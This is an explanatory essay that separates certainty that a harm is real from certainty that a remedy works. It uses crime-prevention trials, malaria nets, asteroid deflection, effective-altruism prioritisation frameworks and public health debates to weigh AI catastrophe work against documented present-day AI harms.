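# Certainty about a problem and certainty about its remedy: setting priorities among AI harms

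## What is the difference between a certain problem and a certain remedy?

Anyone deciding where to put money or effort against a harm has to judge how sure they are that the harm is real and how sure they are that a proposed action would reduce it. Both judgments come up in arguments over which harms from artificial intelligence (AI) deserve attention first. The difference between them is easier to see in crime prevention, where researchers have run trials for decades. One example is Scared Straight, an American programme that took young people on visits to prison.

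*Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013) describes a programme that inmates serving life sentences at a New Jersey prison started in the 1970s. Teenagers who had broken the law, or seemed likely to, sat through an aggressive talk about prison life, often with exaggerated stories of rape and murder. The idea was that seeing prison up close would deter them from crime. In 1979 a television documentary reported that 16 of 17 delinquents had stayed within the law for three months after their visit. More than 30 jurisdictions copied the programme. One estimate put the cost of a Maryland version at less than a dollar per participant.

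The film had no comparison group, so viewers could not tell how many of the 17 would have stayed out of trouble anyway. Petrosino and colleagues gathered nine trials that did have one. The trials covered 946 young people in eight US states, almost all of them male, and the researchers sent some to prison visits and left the others alone, choosing at random or by simple alternation. In the New Jersey trial, 41% of the visitors committed a new offence within six months, against 11% of the comparison group. In other words, 89% of the youths who never saw the programme committed no new offence for six months, which is not far from the film's 94% over three. (The comparison is rough, since some of the youths in the trial had no record of delinquency.)

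Seven of the nine trials reported how many youths in each group reoffended. Petrosino and colleagues pooled these seven and found an odds ratio of 1.68 (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 2.36). The odds of offending are the chance that a youth offends divided by the chance that he does not, and a ratio of 1 would mean that the visits made no difference. If 30% of a group would offend without the programme, a ratio of 1.68 raises that to about 42%. The New Jersey trial had the worst result, but it was also seriously flawed because only eight of the eleven agencies that referred youths to it assigned them correctly. Without that trial, the ratio drops to 1.47, and the lower end of the confidence interval (1.03 to 2.11) is barely above 1.

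The conclusion that Scared Straight did harm may still be too strong. *Effects of Awareness Programs on Juvenile Delinquency* (van der Put, Boekhout van Solinge and colleagues, 2021) combined 13 studies and admitted more kinds of evidence, including later follow-ups and the youths' own reports. It found almost exactly zero effect on delinquency and an improvement in attitudes towards crime. Outright harm would also be unusual. In *Is it fair to say that most social programmes don’t work?*, 80,000 Hours guesses that perhaps 1 to 10% of projects do harm when researchers test them properly, and that weak or no effects are far more common. How much damage Scared Straight did is therefore open to argument, but neither analysis found a reliable fall in offending.

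*Problem certainty* is confidence that a harm exists, or will occur, and is about as large as people claim. *Intervention certainty* is confidence that a given action would reduce the harm, compared with what would have happened without it. In the case of youth crime and prison visits, problem certainty was high from the start, since nobody doubted that teenagers commit crimes. But the film gave almost no grounds for intervention certainty, because it didn't show what would have happened without the visits.

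Intervention certainty can be low because a remedy has been tried and failed, as with Scared Straight, or because nobody has tried it. An untested remedy might be worth a trial, or even a gamble if the stakes are high enough. Trying a remedy again after it has failed in several trials requires some special reason to expect a better result.

*Conflation* here means treating evidence that a harm is real as evidence that a remedy works. A legislator who reasons that youth crime is a serious problem, and that the prison visits should therefore go ahead, has conflated the two. The makers of the 1979 film made a different mistake. They offered poor evidence about the remedy, whereas the legislator offers none. People conflate the two easily, partly because a programme aimed at a real harm tends to attract goodwill whatever its results. In an Illinois trial, the youths, their parents and their teachers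 unanimously supported the visits, although 17% of the visitors had new contact with the police, compared with 12% of the comparison group (a gap small enough to be chance). Petrosino and colleagues note that when bad results came out for California's version, the response was to end the evaluation and keep the programme.

### Four cases

Problem certainty and intervention certainty vary independently, so knowing one tells you little about the other.

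| Harm and remedy | Problem certainty | Intervention certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria and insecticide-treated bed nets | High | High |
| Youth crime and Scared Straight | High | Low: trials found no benefit and possibly harm |
| Asteroid impact and deflection | High that the hazard exists, though a disastrous strike is unlikely in any one century | Partial: one successful test |
| AI catastrophe and work to prevent it | Experts disagree | Experts disagree |

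Malaria is the easy case because there is strong evidence for both the problem and a remedy. The World Health Organization's news release *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025) estimates 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024, most of the deaths among African children under five. The evidence for bed nets is about as good as evidence for a remedy gets. *Insecticide-treated nets for preventing malaria*, a Cochrane review of pooled trials, found that treated nets cut child deaths from all causes by 17% compared with no nets, or 5.6 lives saved each year for every 1,000 children protected. The estimate rests on five trials with about 200,000 participants.

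Even the certainty about nets has limits, because the trials date from 1987 to 2001 and mosquitoes have since become resistant to the standard insecticide. In 2018 the Cochrane reviewers judged that resistance was not a strong enough reason to downgrade the evidence. By 2025 WHO was reporting confirmed resistance in 48 countries and less effective nets as a result. WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026* (2026) reports that newer types of net now make up 84% of those distributed. None of this makes nets a doubtful remedy, but the figure of 5.6 lives comes from trials of older nets, when mosquitoes were less resistant.

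Low probability is different from low certainty. An asteroid strike large enough to cause a global disaster is unlikely in any given century, but astronomers can still be confident that the hazard exists, because they can see the asteroids and old craters on Earth record earlier hits. The European Space Agency's *The Incredible Adventures of the Hera mission* (2026) describes one pair of asteroids, Didymos and its small companion Dimorphos, as typical of thousands that pose an impact risk. Weighing this small chance of an enormous loss against a smaller loss that is already happening calls for a priority calculation, such as the framework that multiplies a cause's importance, tractability and neglectedness.

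The remedy for asteroids has had one real test. In 2022, NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into the asteroid Dimorphos and shifted its orbit, the first time humans had changed the orbit of any object in the Solar System. The European Space Agency's Hera probe arrived in late 2026 to examine the result. The agency's *Hera’s asteroid shows its crater face* (2026) reports that the collision turned one whole side of Dimorphos into a flattened crater. So a spacecraft can push an asteroid of that kind, but a larger or more solid one might respond differently. A real deflection would also require somebody to spot the asteroid years ahead and launch in time, and DART did not test either step. Intervention certainty is therefore well above zero, but much lower than trials have established for bed nets.

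People who have studied AI catastrophe disagree about both the problem and the remedy. No one has observed such a catastrophe, so researchers cannot estimate its rate from past cases, as they can for asteroid impacts. They also cannot run a trial to count how many catastrophes a safety measure prevented. They can test whether a measure changes the behaviour of today's systems, but they need further argument to conclude that it makes catastrophe less likely.

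### Three claims inside "the harm is real"

People who call a harm real may be claiming that it exists, that it is large, or that they know what causes it. Each claim needs its own evidence, but someone who has shown that a harm exists often gets credit for all three.

Suppose an audit finds that a company's hiring software rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men. That establishes that the harm exists. Its size depends on how many employers use the software, how many women it turned away, and whether they found comparable work elsewhere. The cause could be the past hiring decisions the software learned from or a criterion the employer chose, such as an unbroken work history. The right remedy depends on the cause, since retraining the software on better data will do little if the employer's criterion is producing the gap.

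Supporters of Scared Straight seem to have been wrong about causes. They assumed that teenagers offend because prison does not frighten them enough, and that changing their attitudes would change their behaviour. In the California trial, the teenagers who visited the prison did better than the comparison group on all eight measures of attitude, but 81% of them were arrested within the following year, against 67% of the comparison group. Nobody has established why. One suggestion was that brutal talks by inmates provoke the behaviour they are supposed to prevent, but Petrosino and colleagues point out that one of the worst results came from a Michigan reformatory tour with no inmate talk, after which 43% of the visitors reoffended, against 17% of the comparison group. The trials did not measure the steps between a prison visit and a later crime, so we cannot tell from them which explanation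 is right.

Knowing the cause of a problem does help in choosing a remedy. Nets were a sensible thing to try against malaria because mosquitoes carry the parasite, but it took large trials to find out how many deaths they prevent. A causal account that sounds just as sensible can lead to a programme that does nothing. In the case of AI catastrophe, people disagree instead about whether AI has any serious chance of causing human extinction, and by what route. Hardly anyone disputes that extinction would be a very large harm.

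### The dispute over AI

*AI catastrophe work* is research, policy and advocacy meant to prevent AI from causing mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. People in the field usually call it AI safety. They include academics, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, and staff at companies that build the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Häggström (2024) describes the basic worry in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. Developers may soon build a machine far better than any human at the skills needed to take over the world, and unless they manage to give it goals that fit human values, it may pursue other goals at humanity's expense. Much of the work is therefore on alignment, getting an AI system's goals to match what people want. A growing part of the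 field also wants to slow AI development.

The objection that present harms should take priority comes mostly from AI ethics, a neighbouring field. Its concerns include biased decisions, deepfakes and misinformation, invasion of privacy, the use of creative work without permission, and AI's energy consumption. Many of these are *documented AI harms*, meaning harms from systems already in use, recorded by measurement, investigation or court finding. Some of the concerns are partly forecasts, such as the damage that deepfakes may do to democracy. The critics say that talk of extinction takes attention and money away from people AI is hurting now, a complaint that grew louder after two open letters on extreme AI risk in the spring of 2023. Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mainly on the safety side, finds that the calls to step back come mostly from the ethics side, and that safety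 researchers seldom ask ethicists to stop their work. He also stresses that the boundary between the fields is loose.

The critics are right that many documented harms are more certain problems than AI catastrophe. It is less clear what this implies for priorities, because money spent on a documented harm does good only if it pays for something that reduces that harm. Critics who argue directly from evidence of harm to a claim on resources may be confusing certainty about the problem with certainty about the remedy, or they may have another reason for putting present harms first. People who work on catastrophe could be making a similar mistake if they treat the size of the possible loss as evidence that their own research and policies would make it less likely. The question to settle is whether either side actually reasons this way, and how much that should change where money and effort go.

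## How do the two kinds of certainty enter a priority calculation?

A donor needs a common measure to compare a documented harm with a possible catastrophe. The best-known way to get one is the *ITN framework*, which compares causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness. It comes from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out where money and labour do the most good, and many supporters of AI catastrophe work use it to argue for their cause.

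### From three questions to three ratios

The framework began with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends a few. In *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2013) planned to ask of every cause what the problem was, what people could do about it, and who else was working on it. He wanted causes that attracted little philanthropic money relative to their importance and tractability. GiveWell Labs later became Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving.

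The first two questions come close to the distinction between certainty about a problem and certainty about its remedy, and Karnofsky kept them apart in practice. His *GiveWell Labs Update (September 2013)* listed looser immigration rules as a promising cause because research suggested enormous benefits and few groups were arguing for looser rules on humanitarian grounds. But he doubted whether anyone could achieve benefits as large as the research had estimated.

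Karnofsky's version relied on judgment. In late 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave "tractability" a mathematical meaning. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) derives a formula for the expected benefit of each dollar spent on research, to help set priorities among problems when nobody knows how hard they are, such as building an economical fusion reactor or a machine superintelligence. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours built its own scoring system on this version. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, it stopped scoring solvability (its word for tractability) qualitatively and began asking what share of a problem would be solved by doubling resources.

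The EA Forum's *ITN framework*, a reference entry on effective altruism's main discussion site, sets out the three ratios.

| Factor | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Importance | good done ÷ % of the problem solved |
| Tractability | % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources |
| Neglectedness | % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar |

When we multiply the three ratios, "% of the problem solved" cancels because it is on the bottom of the first ratio and the top of the second. "% increase in resources" cancels in the same way. That leaves good done per extra dollar, which is what a donor wants to know.

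Suppose that solving a problem completely would do 1,000 units of good, where a unit might be one year of healthy life. Solving each 1% of the problem then does 10 units of good. If the world spends $1 million a year on it, an extra $10,000 is a 1% increase. If a 1% increase in resources solves 0.2% of the problem, the $10,000 buys 2 units of good, or 0.0002 units per dollar (10 × 0.2 × 1/10,000).

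80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much, and adds the scores instead of multiplying the factors. It uses this scale because problems differ so much. Annual spending on global health, for instance, is about $300 billion, while spending against factory farming is under $100 million. The scores are very rough, so 80,000 Hours has reasonable confidence in a ranking only when two problems are at least four points apart (a factor of 100). It regards a gap of three points (about 30-fold) as a close call.

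### Where the probabilities go

The example above took for granted that the problem existed and that extra money would solve a known share of it. When either is in doubt, we need the *expected value*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If a problem has a 50% chance of being real, the expected good from solving 1% of it is half what it would be if the problem were certain. So problem certainty scales importance. (To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat a problem here as either real at full size or not real at all.)

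A problem's tractability score rises in proportion to the certainty that the remedy will work. 80,000 Hours gives a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same score as a certain 10% reduction in it. Neglectedness depends on how much money and labour already go to the problem, which has little to do with either kind of certainty.

Conflating the two kinds of certainty means scoring a problem's tractability using evidence of its importance. Ageing shows why this is a mistake. According to 80,000 Hours, ageing accounts for almost two-thirds of the world's ill health in some way, and only a tiny number of institutes work on its causes. But many scientists think it is very hard to do anything about, and the size of the problem is not evidence that they are wrong.

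For a particular remedy, the calculation is:

Expected good = size of the harm × share removed if the remedy works × P(real) × P(works, given that the problem is real)

The last term has to be a conditional probability, the chance that the remedy works if the problem is real. Multiplying it by the chance that the problem is real gives the chance that both are true, even if the two are related. Using the remedy's overall chance of working instead would be correct only if the two were independent, and often they are not.

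*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* uses an example to show how large the error can be. Someone tosses a coin to decide which of two puzzles to put in a box. One pays $1,000 but is almost impossible to solve in an hour (a 0.1% chance, say), and the other pays $1 and can almost certainly be solved (99%). The average prize is about $500 and the average chance of success is about 50%, so multiplying the averages suggests that an hour's work is worth $250. It is worth about $1, because the large prize comes only with the puzzle you will almost certainly fail to solve.

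The same thing could happen with a safety method for AI. Engineers might give a method a 50% chance of keeping future systems under control by averaging a 90% chance if the systems turn out to be fairly docile and a 10% chance if they turn out to be dangerous. Only the 10% belongs in the calculation, because docile systems would not cause a catastrophe even without the method.

### A worked comparison

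In a simple example, two problems would each cause 1,000 units of harm if real, and their remedies cost the same. Problem A is certain to be real, but its remedy has a 10% chance of working. Problem B has a 50% chance of being real, and if it is real, its remedy has a 50% chance of working. Either remedy removes 20% of the harm if it works.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm, if real | 1,000 | 1,000 |
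| Chance that the problem is real | 100% | 50% |
| Chance that the remedy works, if the problem is real | 10% | 50% |
| Share of the harm removed, if the remedy works | 20% | 20% |
| Expected good | 20 units | 50 units |

Working on B does two and a half times as much expected good as working on A, although nobody knows whether B exists. If the chance that B is real fell below 20%, working on A would do more. The same would be true if B's figures reflected the engineers' mistake and the remedy had a 10% chance of working if B is real, instead of 50%, because B would then be worth only 10 units.

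Remedies can also do harm. Suppose A's remedy has a 20% chance of making A worse by 5%, or 50 units, on top of its 10% chance of working. This risk lowers the remedy's expected value by 10 units, from 20 to 10. B would then take priority unless its chance of being real was below 10%. B's remedy could also do harm, some of it even if B isn't real. For example, rules that slow down a useful technology do harm whether or not the technology is dangerous. If such harm came to 20 units in either case, the expected value of B's remedy would fall from 50 units to 30.

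Some people would still choose A, perhaps because they feel a special duty to those already suffering. That is a reason to depart from expected value, though, and it needs its own defence.

The multiplication also determines how much better evidence can change a priority. If a harm is already 90% certain, proving it beyond doubt raises the expected value of working on it by 11%. Raising the chance that the remedy works from 10% to 30% triples it. For a harm that most people already accept, then, one more study documenting it can do little for its priority, while a remedy that works better could do a great deal. The arithmetic is symmetrical, so for a doubtful problem the reverse can hold. Moving the chance that a catastrophe is real from 2% to 20% multiplies the value of preventing it by ten. (Whether it is worth paying to find out is a question about the value of information.)

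### Why uncertain estimates should shrink

The comparison took its probabilities as given. In practice, somebody has to estimate how well a remedy works, and the estimate may be badly wrong. This affects the expected value even if the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, as Karnofsky explains in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011).

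Karnofsky begins by observing that most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5 stars. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, accounts for the number of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, 3.66, to each beer's real ones. Under its formula, the restaurant with three perfect reviews would score 3.97 and the one with 200 reviews would score 4.70.

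The imaginary reviews act as a *prior*, which is what you would have expected before seeing the evidence. GiveWell proposes treating both the prior for a charity's effect and the error in the estimate as normal distributions (bell curves). The best adjusted estimate is then an average of the prior mean and the new estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation).

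Suppose that remedies of some kind typically do 1 unit of good per dollar, with a standard deviation of 1, and that a new study estimates that one of them does 10. If the study's standard error is also 1, the prior and the study get equal weight, and the adjusted figure is 5.5. If the standard error is 3, the study's variance is 9, compared with 1 for the prior. The study then gets only a tenth of the weight, and the adjusted figure is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9, less than twice the figure for a typical remedy.

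A large trial puts a second remedy at 4 units, with a standard error of 0.5. The trial gets 80% of the weight, so the adjusted estimate is 3.4. The better-tested remedy now ranks higher, although its original estimate was less than half as high. Once estimates are shrunk as much as they should be, expected value favours well-tested remedies, even for a donor who isn't cautious by temperament.

Shrinkage matters even more to someone who picks the best of many options, because the highest estimate is usually too high. If ten remedies each do 1 unit of good and we estimate each with a standard error of 3, the highest estimate will be about 5.6 units on average. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out that supporters of the Bayesian correction disagree about how easy it is to apply. Luke Muehlhauser, an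 analyst at Open Philanthropy, called it straightforward, whereas Karnofsky saw serious difficulties in applying it formally.

The main difficulty is choosing the prior. A beer site can use the average score of its beers, but for a charity that treats parasitic worms, the right comparison might be other deworming charities, all health charities or all charities, and nobody has good figures for any of them. In the comments on GiveWell's post, David Barry calculated how much this could matter. He started with an estimate that treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, saves a life for $100, and assumed that only the best 5% of charities doing this work achieve that. If the middle 95% of those charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, a typical one spends about $4,500 to save a life. If they differ by only a factor of ten, it spends about $260. Two donors with the same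 estimate could therefore start from priors that differ by a factor of 17.

There is some evidence about how often remedies work in general. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* quotes David Anderson, of the Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy, who estimates that perhaps 75% or more of rigorously tested social programmes have small, no or negative effects. If we took that as a guide and cut the chance that B's remedy works from 50% to 25%, B would be worth 25 units, still slightly more than A. It is unclear how well a record of social programmes predicts the success of, say, technical research on AI.

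Karnofsky also used the argument against people who say that charities reducing extinction risk must be best because the stakes are so high that any imaginable chance of success is enough. His extreme case is "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger threatens to harm an enormous number of people unless you hand over a few dollars. Even a seemingly cautious assumption, such as a 99.99% chance that the threat is empty, leaves an expected harm of 0.0001 times whatever number the stranger names, and the stranger can always name a larger one.

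Shrinkage gives a different answer. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The estimated benefit of paying is *X*, and its standard error is also *X* because the estimate is little more than a guess. The adjusted value is then *X*/(*X*² + 1), which is about 0.1 when *X* is 10 and 0.01 when *X* is 100, so a more extreme claim deserves less weight.

The result depends on the shape of the prior. In a reply to the post, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that estimates need adjusting but denied that a normal or log-normal distribution is right for cases like this. His reply did not propose an alternative. A prior that gave extreme outcomes more probability would shrink large estimates less. The result also assumes that the error grows as fast as the claim, which need not be true if there is independent evidence about how a catastrophe could happen or how to prevent it.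 So Karnofsky's argument is a good reason not to fund AI catastrophe work solely because the stakes are large, but it does not show that the work has little expected value.

### Does the framework survive its critics?

The most common complaint is about neglectedness. *Against neglectedness* points out that the middle terms of the formula cancel, so they affect the answer no more than any other quantity we might multiply and divide by. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* replies that the formula is just the chain rule from calculus, which breaks one rate of change into several. Both are right, and the middle terms are useful only if people find the three ratios easier to estimate than the total.

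The distinction between the two certainties holds whichever side of this argument is right. If we dropped neglectedness and defined tractability as the share of a problem solved per extra dollar, intervention certainty would still scale tractability in the same way. The main danger is that people will use neglectedness as a substitute for evidence about a remedy. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025) notes that cancer kills about eight times as many people as tuberculosis but gets about 100 times as much research money. That is a reason to suspect that the next dollar would go further on tuberculosis, because researchers tend to take the easiest opportunities first, but we would still need to know whether there is a promising line of tuberculosis research to fund. The suspicion may also be wrong. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that diminishing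 returns do not guarantee that money does more good in neglected causes, and *A cause can be too neglected* points out that set-up costs can make it harder to help in a field where nobody is working yet.

*Against neglectedness* also shows that the ratios are undefined for a new cause. If nobody has spent anything on a problem, the first dollar is an infinite percentage increase, and calculating tractability involves dividing by zero. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that at least $1 million already goes to any problem unless a thorough search shows otherwise. A cleaner solution is to ask what a particular project would achieve for its cost, as in the comparison of A and B, without using percentages. The two probabilities still make sense for a new cause, but the second is hard to estimate because no one has tried any remedies.

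Some problems are neglected even though people have an idea of what to do about them. Coefficient Giving's example is lead poisoning, which causes over 1.5 million deaths a year but received only $10–15 million a year from philanthropists before 2024. After a study found lead in turmeric in Bangladesh and the authorities acted, blood lead levels fell by roughly 30%. This before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a trial, but much stronger than the evidence available for most neglected causes.

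In a 2022 post, which the EA Forum's *Tractability* lists as further reading, Thomas Kwa argues that most problems differ little in tractability. He assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of resources solves about the same share of a problem. His baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved when resources double. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to reach the same 10% chance. Kwa thinks most solvable problems are easier than that, even founding a colony on Mars. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would be solved by a single doubling, and such problems are rare. The tractability of most problems should therefore lie within a factor of 100 of each other. In the scoring system 80,000 Hours uses, neglectedness can vary by a factor of a million and scale by a factor of 100 million. If Kwa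 is right, neglectedness and scale will usually decide which problem comes first, and doubts about remedies will seldom change the order.

The model in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* helps to explain why tractability might vary so little. Suppose that a problem yields nothing until it is completely solved, and that solving it could take anywhere from 1,000 to 1 million years of work, with each tenfold step equally likely. If the effort already planned falls in that range, doubling it adds log 2 ÷ log 1,000, or about 10 percentage points, to the chance of success, which matches Kwa's baseline. For doubling to add only 1 percentage point, the uncertainty would have to span 30 factors of ten, which seems implausible for any real problem.

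The essay uses the same model to warn against estimating the effort AI alignment requires as a single number. Someone who sets that number just above the effort the world is going to put in will conclude that a little more would change the outcome. With realistic uncertainty, even doubling the effort changes the outcome only about one time in ten. That may be enough to justify the work, but it is a much lower intervention certainty than someone using the single number would expect.

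The model assumes that some amount of effort within the range will solve the problem. Kwa accepts that his conclusion fails if a problem has no solution, if returns are far from logarithmic or if nobody has a plan of attack. For AI catastrophe, much of the disagreement is about whether there is a workable plan of attack. If there were a 90% chance that no current approach could ever work, the 10% gain from a doubling would fall to 1%. So someone has to judge intervention certainty before Kwa's argument can be applied.

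Kwa also compares whole problems and assumes that extra money goes to reasonable uses. A particular remedy can have no effect or a negative one, even if the problem is tractable. For example, youth crime may be about as tractable as other social problems, but that didn't justify funding prison visits to reduce it.

Coefficient Giving has moved some way toward Kwa's position, though for a practical reason. It has found tractability hard to predict over several years, so it now puts much more weight on importance than it did a decade ago and somewhat less on tractability. For instance, it was an early funder of the American movement to allow more housing, which looked difficult but went on to win major changes in New York and California. This policy suits a funder that can stay with a problem for years while people look for remedies, but a donor considering one specific proposal has less reason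 to follow it.

Relying on size has another weakness because size depends on where we draw the boundary of a problem. 80,000 Hours warns that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it. For example, a charity that vaccinates children in one district could describe its cause as vaccinating every child in the region, including a thousand times as many who live behind a front line that it cannot cross. On paper, importance would rise 1,000-fold. If we assume, following Kwa, that tractability can't have fallen by more than a factor of 100, the charity would look at least ten times better, although it would be vaccinating the same children with the same money. To avoid this, the charity would have to count only the children it could reach.

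## How do public health and programme evaluation keep the two apart?

Every year, health ministries face a choice like the vaccination charity's. They know roughly how many people each disease kills, but they know much less about what their spending on clinics, vaccines and laws achieves. Public health researchers have developed ways to describe the size of a problem separately from the value of a remedy, and they have argued for decades about how much the size should count when setting priorities. Evaluators of social programmes have added a way to find out why a remedy failed.

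### Three types of evidence

Brownson, Shelton and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting concepts of evidence in implementation science*, sort the evidence behind health policy into three types. *Type 1 evidence* is about the causes of a health problem and the size of its burden. *Type 2 evidence* is about whether interventions work, and *type 3 evidence* is about how to carry them out in a particular setting. Type 1 evidence alone gives grounds for thinking that something should be done, but knowing what to do requires type 2 evidence, and knowing how to do it requires type 3.

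Stronks, Rod and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a complex systems model of evidence for public health*, use smoking as an example. Research linking smoking to lung cancer is type 1 evidence, and the finding that higher cigarette prices reduce smoking is type 2. Type 3 evidence would include the finding that rules on tobacco sales need officers with the power to penalise shops that break them. A government could be certain that smoking kills without knowing whether a tax would reduce smoking, and it could pass a good law that shopkeepers ignore.

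Problem certainty therefore rests on type 1 evidence, while intervention certainty needs the other two types. Suppose trials give a measure an 80% chance of working when it is run well, and a particular city has a 50% chance of running it well. If a badly run version does nothing, the measure has a 40% chance of working in that city, which is half what a council would expect if it looked only at the trials.

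Brownson and colleagues report that public health has by far the most type 1 evidence, which concerns the problem, and the least type 3, which concerns how to deliver a remedy. National planning exercises have shown a similar imbalance. Fox-Rushby (2002), in *Disability Adjusted Life Years (DALYs) for Decision-Making*, describes a 1996 review of studies in which countries measured their burden of disease, partly to help set health priorities. Five of the countries used no cost data, another four had costs for fewer than 20 interventions, and only three concentrated on cost-effectiveness. One likely reason is that a survey is enough to describe a disease, whereas testing a remedy takes a comparison group and some years of follow-up. Research on delivery then has to wait until there is a remedy worth delivering. A large body of evidence about a problem may therefore include nothing about how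 to solve it.

Malekinejad, Horvath and colleagues (2018) observe in *The discordance between evidence and health policy in the United States* that health authorities may recommend a policy without solid evidence because politicians and the public want a problem solved. Their examples are teenage pregnancy and breast cancer. They also describe the opposite failure, in which policymakers ignore recommendations supported by good type 2 evidence. Their main examples of this are childhood obesity and HIV among people who inject drugs.

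Stronks and colleagues think the three types need revising because people and companies adapt to an intervention. When one government taxed sugar, for example, manufacturers found ways to limit the effect on their sales. A remedy that worked in a trial may therefore stop working once an industry has had time to adapt. They recommend studying sets of actions that change the whole system behind a problem. This approach may suit problems like smoking better, but it makes intervention certainty harder to reach because comparison groups for whole systems are hard to find.

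### Does the size of a disease matter?

In 1993 the World Bank's *World Development Report* introduced a unit for measuring disease, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost. Dying 30 years early counts as 30 DALYs. Living for 10 years with a condition that has a disability weight of 0.2, on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death), counts as two. The original version also discounted future years by 3% a year and gave more weight to years lived between the ages of 20 and 40. A disease's burden is the total number of DALYs for everyone with the disease. Christopher Murray and Alan Lopez led the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimated these totals for the whole world.

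Critics soon objected to using the totals to set priorities. Mooney, Irwig and Leeder (1997), in *Priority setting in health care*, argued that the totals would draw attention to big problems instead of "best buys", and that calculating them would occupy analysts who could be working out how cost-effective interventions are. They wanted planners to start with current spending and ask whether moving $1,000 or $1 million from one programme to another would do more good.

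Suppose that disease A causes 1 million DALYs a year in a country and disease B causes 50,000. Spending another $1 million on A would avert 500 DALYs, and spending it on B would avert 5,000. The money should go to B, even though A's burden is 20 times as large. A planner who knew how many DALYs the $1 million would avert in each case would not need to know either disease's total.

The health economist Alan Williams made a similar case in *Calculating the global burden of disease* (Williams, 1999). As Fox-Rushby recounts, he saw no link between the total burden of a disease and how much we can benefit from acting on it. He also contrasted totals and averages with what can be done at the margin. For instance, a vaccination programme might have averted 100,000 DALYs for $10 million, an average of $100 each. If the children it has missed live in remote villages, the next $1 million might avert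 only 2,000 DALYs, at $500 each. A ministry deciding whether to expand the programme needs the $500 figure.

Mooney and Wiseman (2000), in the editorial *Burden of disease and priority setting*, argued that setting priorities by burden would be unfair as well as inefficient. *World Health Report 2000*, another of their editorials (Mooney and Wiseman, 2000), summed up the usual objection to burden analysis, which is that it measures problems and not the value of solutions. These critics wanted to set priorities by marginal cost-effectiveness and equity instead. Mooney, Irwig and Leeder denied that burden figures would even help to share money fairly between populations, because health services can do more about some diseases than others. They preferred to define need as the capacity to benefit from health services. Under that definition, though, people with an untreatable disease would count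 as having little need, however badly off they were.

According to Fox-Rushby, Murray and Lopez (2000) replied to Williams in *Progress and directions in refining the Global Burden of Disease approach* that they did not regard burden as the only input to a decision, and that planners had to rely on estimates because there was so little evidence about the cost-effectiveness of interventions. In *A critical examination of summary measures of population health*, Murray, Salomon and Mathers describe other uses for such measures. Without them, conditions that disable people tend to get less attention than conditions that kill. Changes in these measures also provide a natural unit for the benefits of an intervention.

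Williams disagreed that a shortage of evidence about remedies justified relying on burden. In *Comments on the response by Murray and Lopez* (Williams, 2000), he warned that the shortage could perpetuate itself, because burden studies would take scarce research money from economic evaluations.

Williams seems right about spending on existing treatments. Murray and his colleagues are right that health planners need a common unit, but researchers can report the DALYs a treatment averts in a trial without adding up the disease's total burden. That total becomes useful when nobody has measured the effect of extra spending directly. A planner then has to estimate both the size of the problem and the share a remedy would remove, and multiply them, as in the formula for expected good.

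Fox-Rushby describes a project in which planners in two districts of Tanzania used both burden and cost-effectiveness data to decide how to spend an extra 80 cents per person. The reported 28% fall in infant mortality between 1999 and 2000 is encouraging, but a change over one year could have had other causes. We also can't tell from it how much the burden data helped beyond the cost-effectiveness data.

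Williams, though a critic, saw "some limited validity" in using burden to guide research funding, because we might not want to spend vast amounts on eliminating a disease that does little harm. Nobody can measure the marginal benefit of a cure that does not exist yet, but the size of the disease sets an upper limit. If a disease causes 10,000 DALYs a year, even a perfect cure can't avert more than that. Mooney, Irwig and Leeder made a similar concession, that the size of a problem might help to decide where to start reviewing the evidence on interventions, though they thought people usually knew the size well enough already.

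Even for research, Williams thought burden was an incomplete guide. It leaves out research that aims to relieve symptoms or reduce the side effects of drugs. A cheap, successful project on a minor disease can also do more good than an expensive failure on a major one. If a disease causes 1 million DALYs a year, research with a 2% chance of curing it would avert 20,000 DALYs a year in expectation, but the burden figure doesn't show whether the chance is 2% or 0.02%.

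Wang's *On the unfairness of the "fair-share principle" for health research* criticises a proposal by the philosopher Philip Kitcher to fund research on each disease in proportion to the suffering it causes, leaving aside differences in tractability. Kitcher was responding to an imbalance in research spending. In 2000 the Global Forum for Health Research reported that less than 10% of it went to conditions responsible for 90% of the global disease burden.

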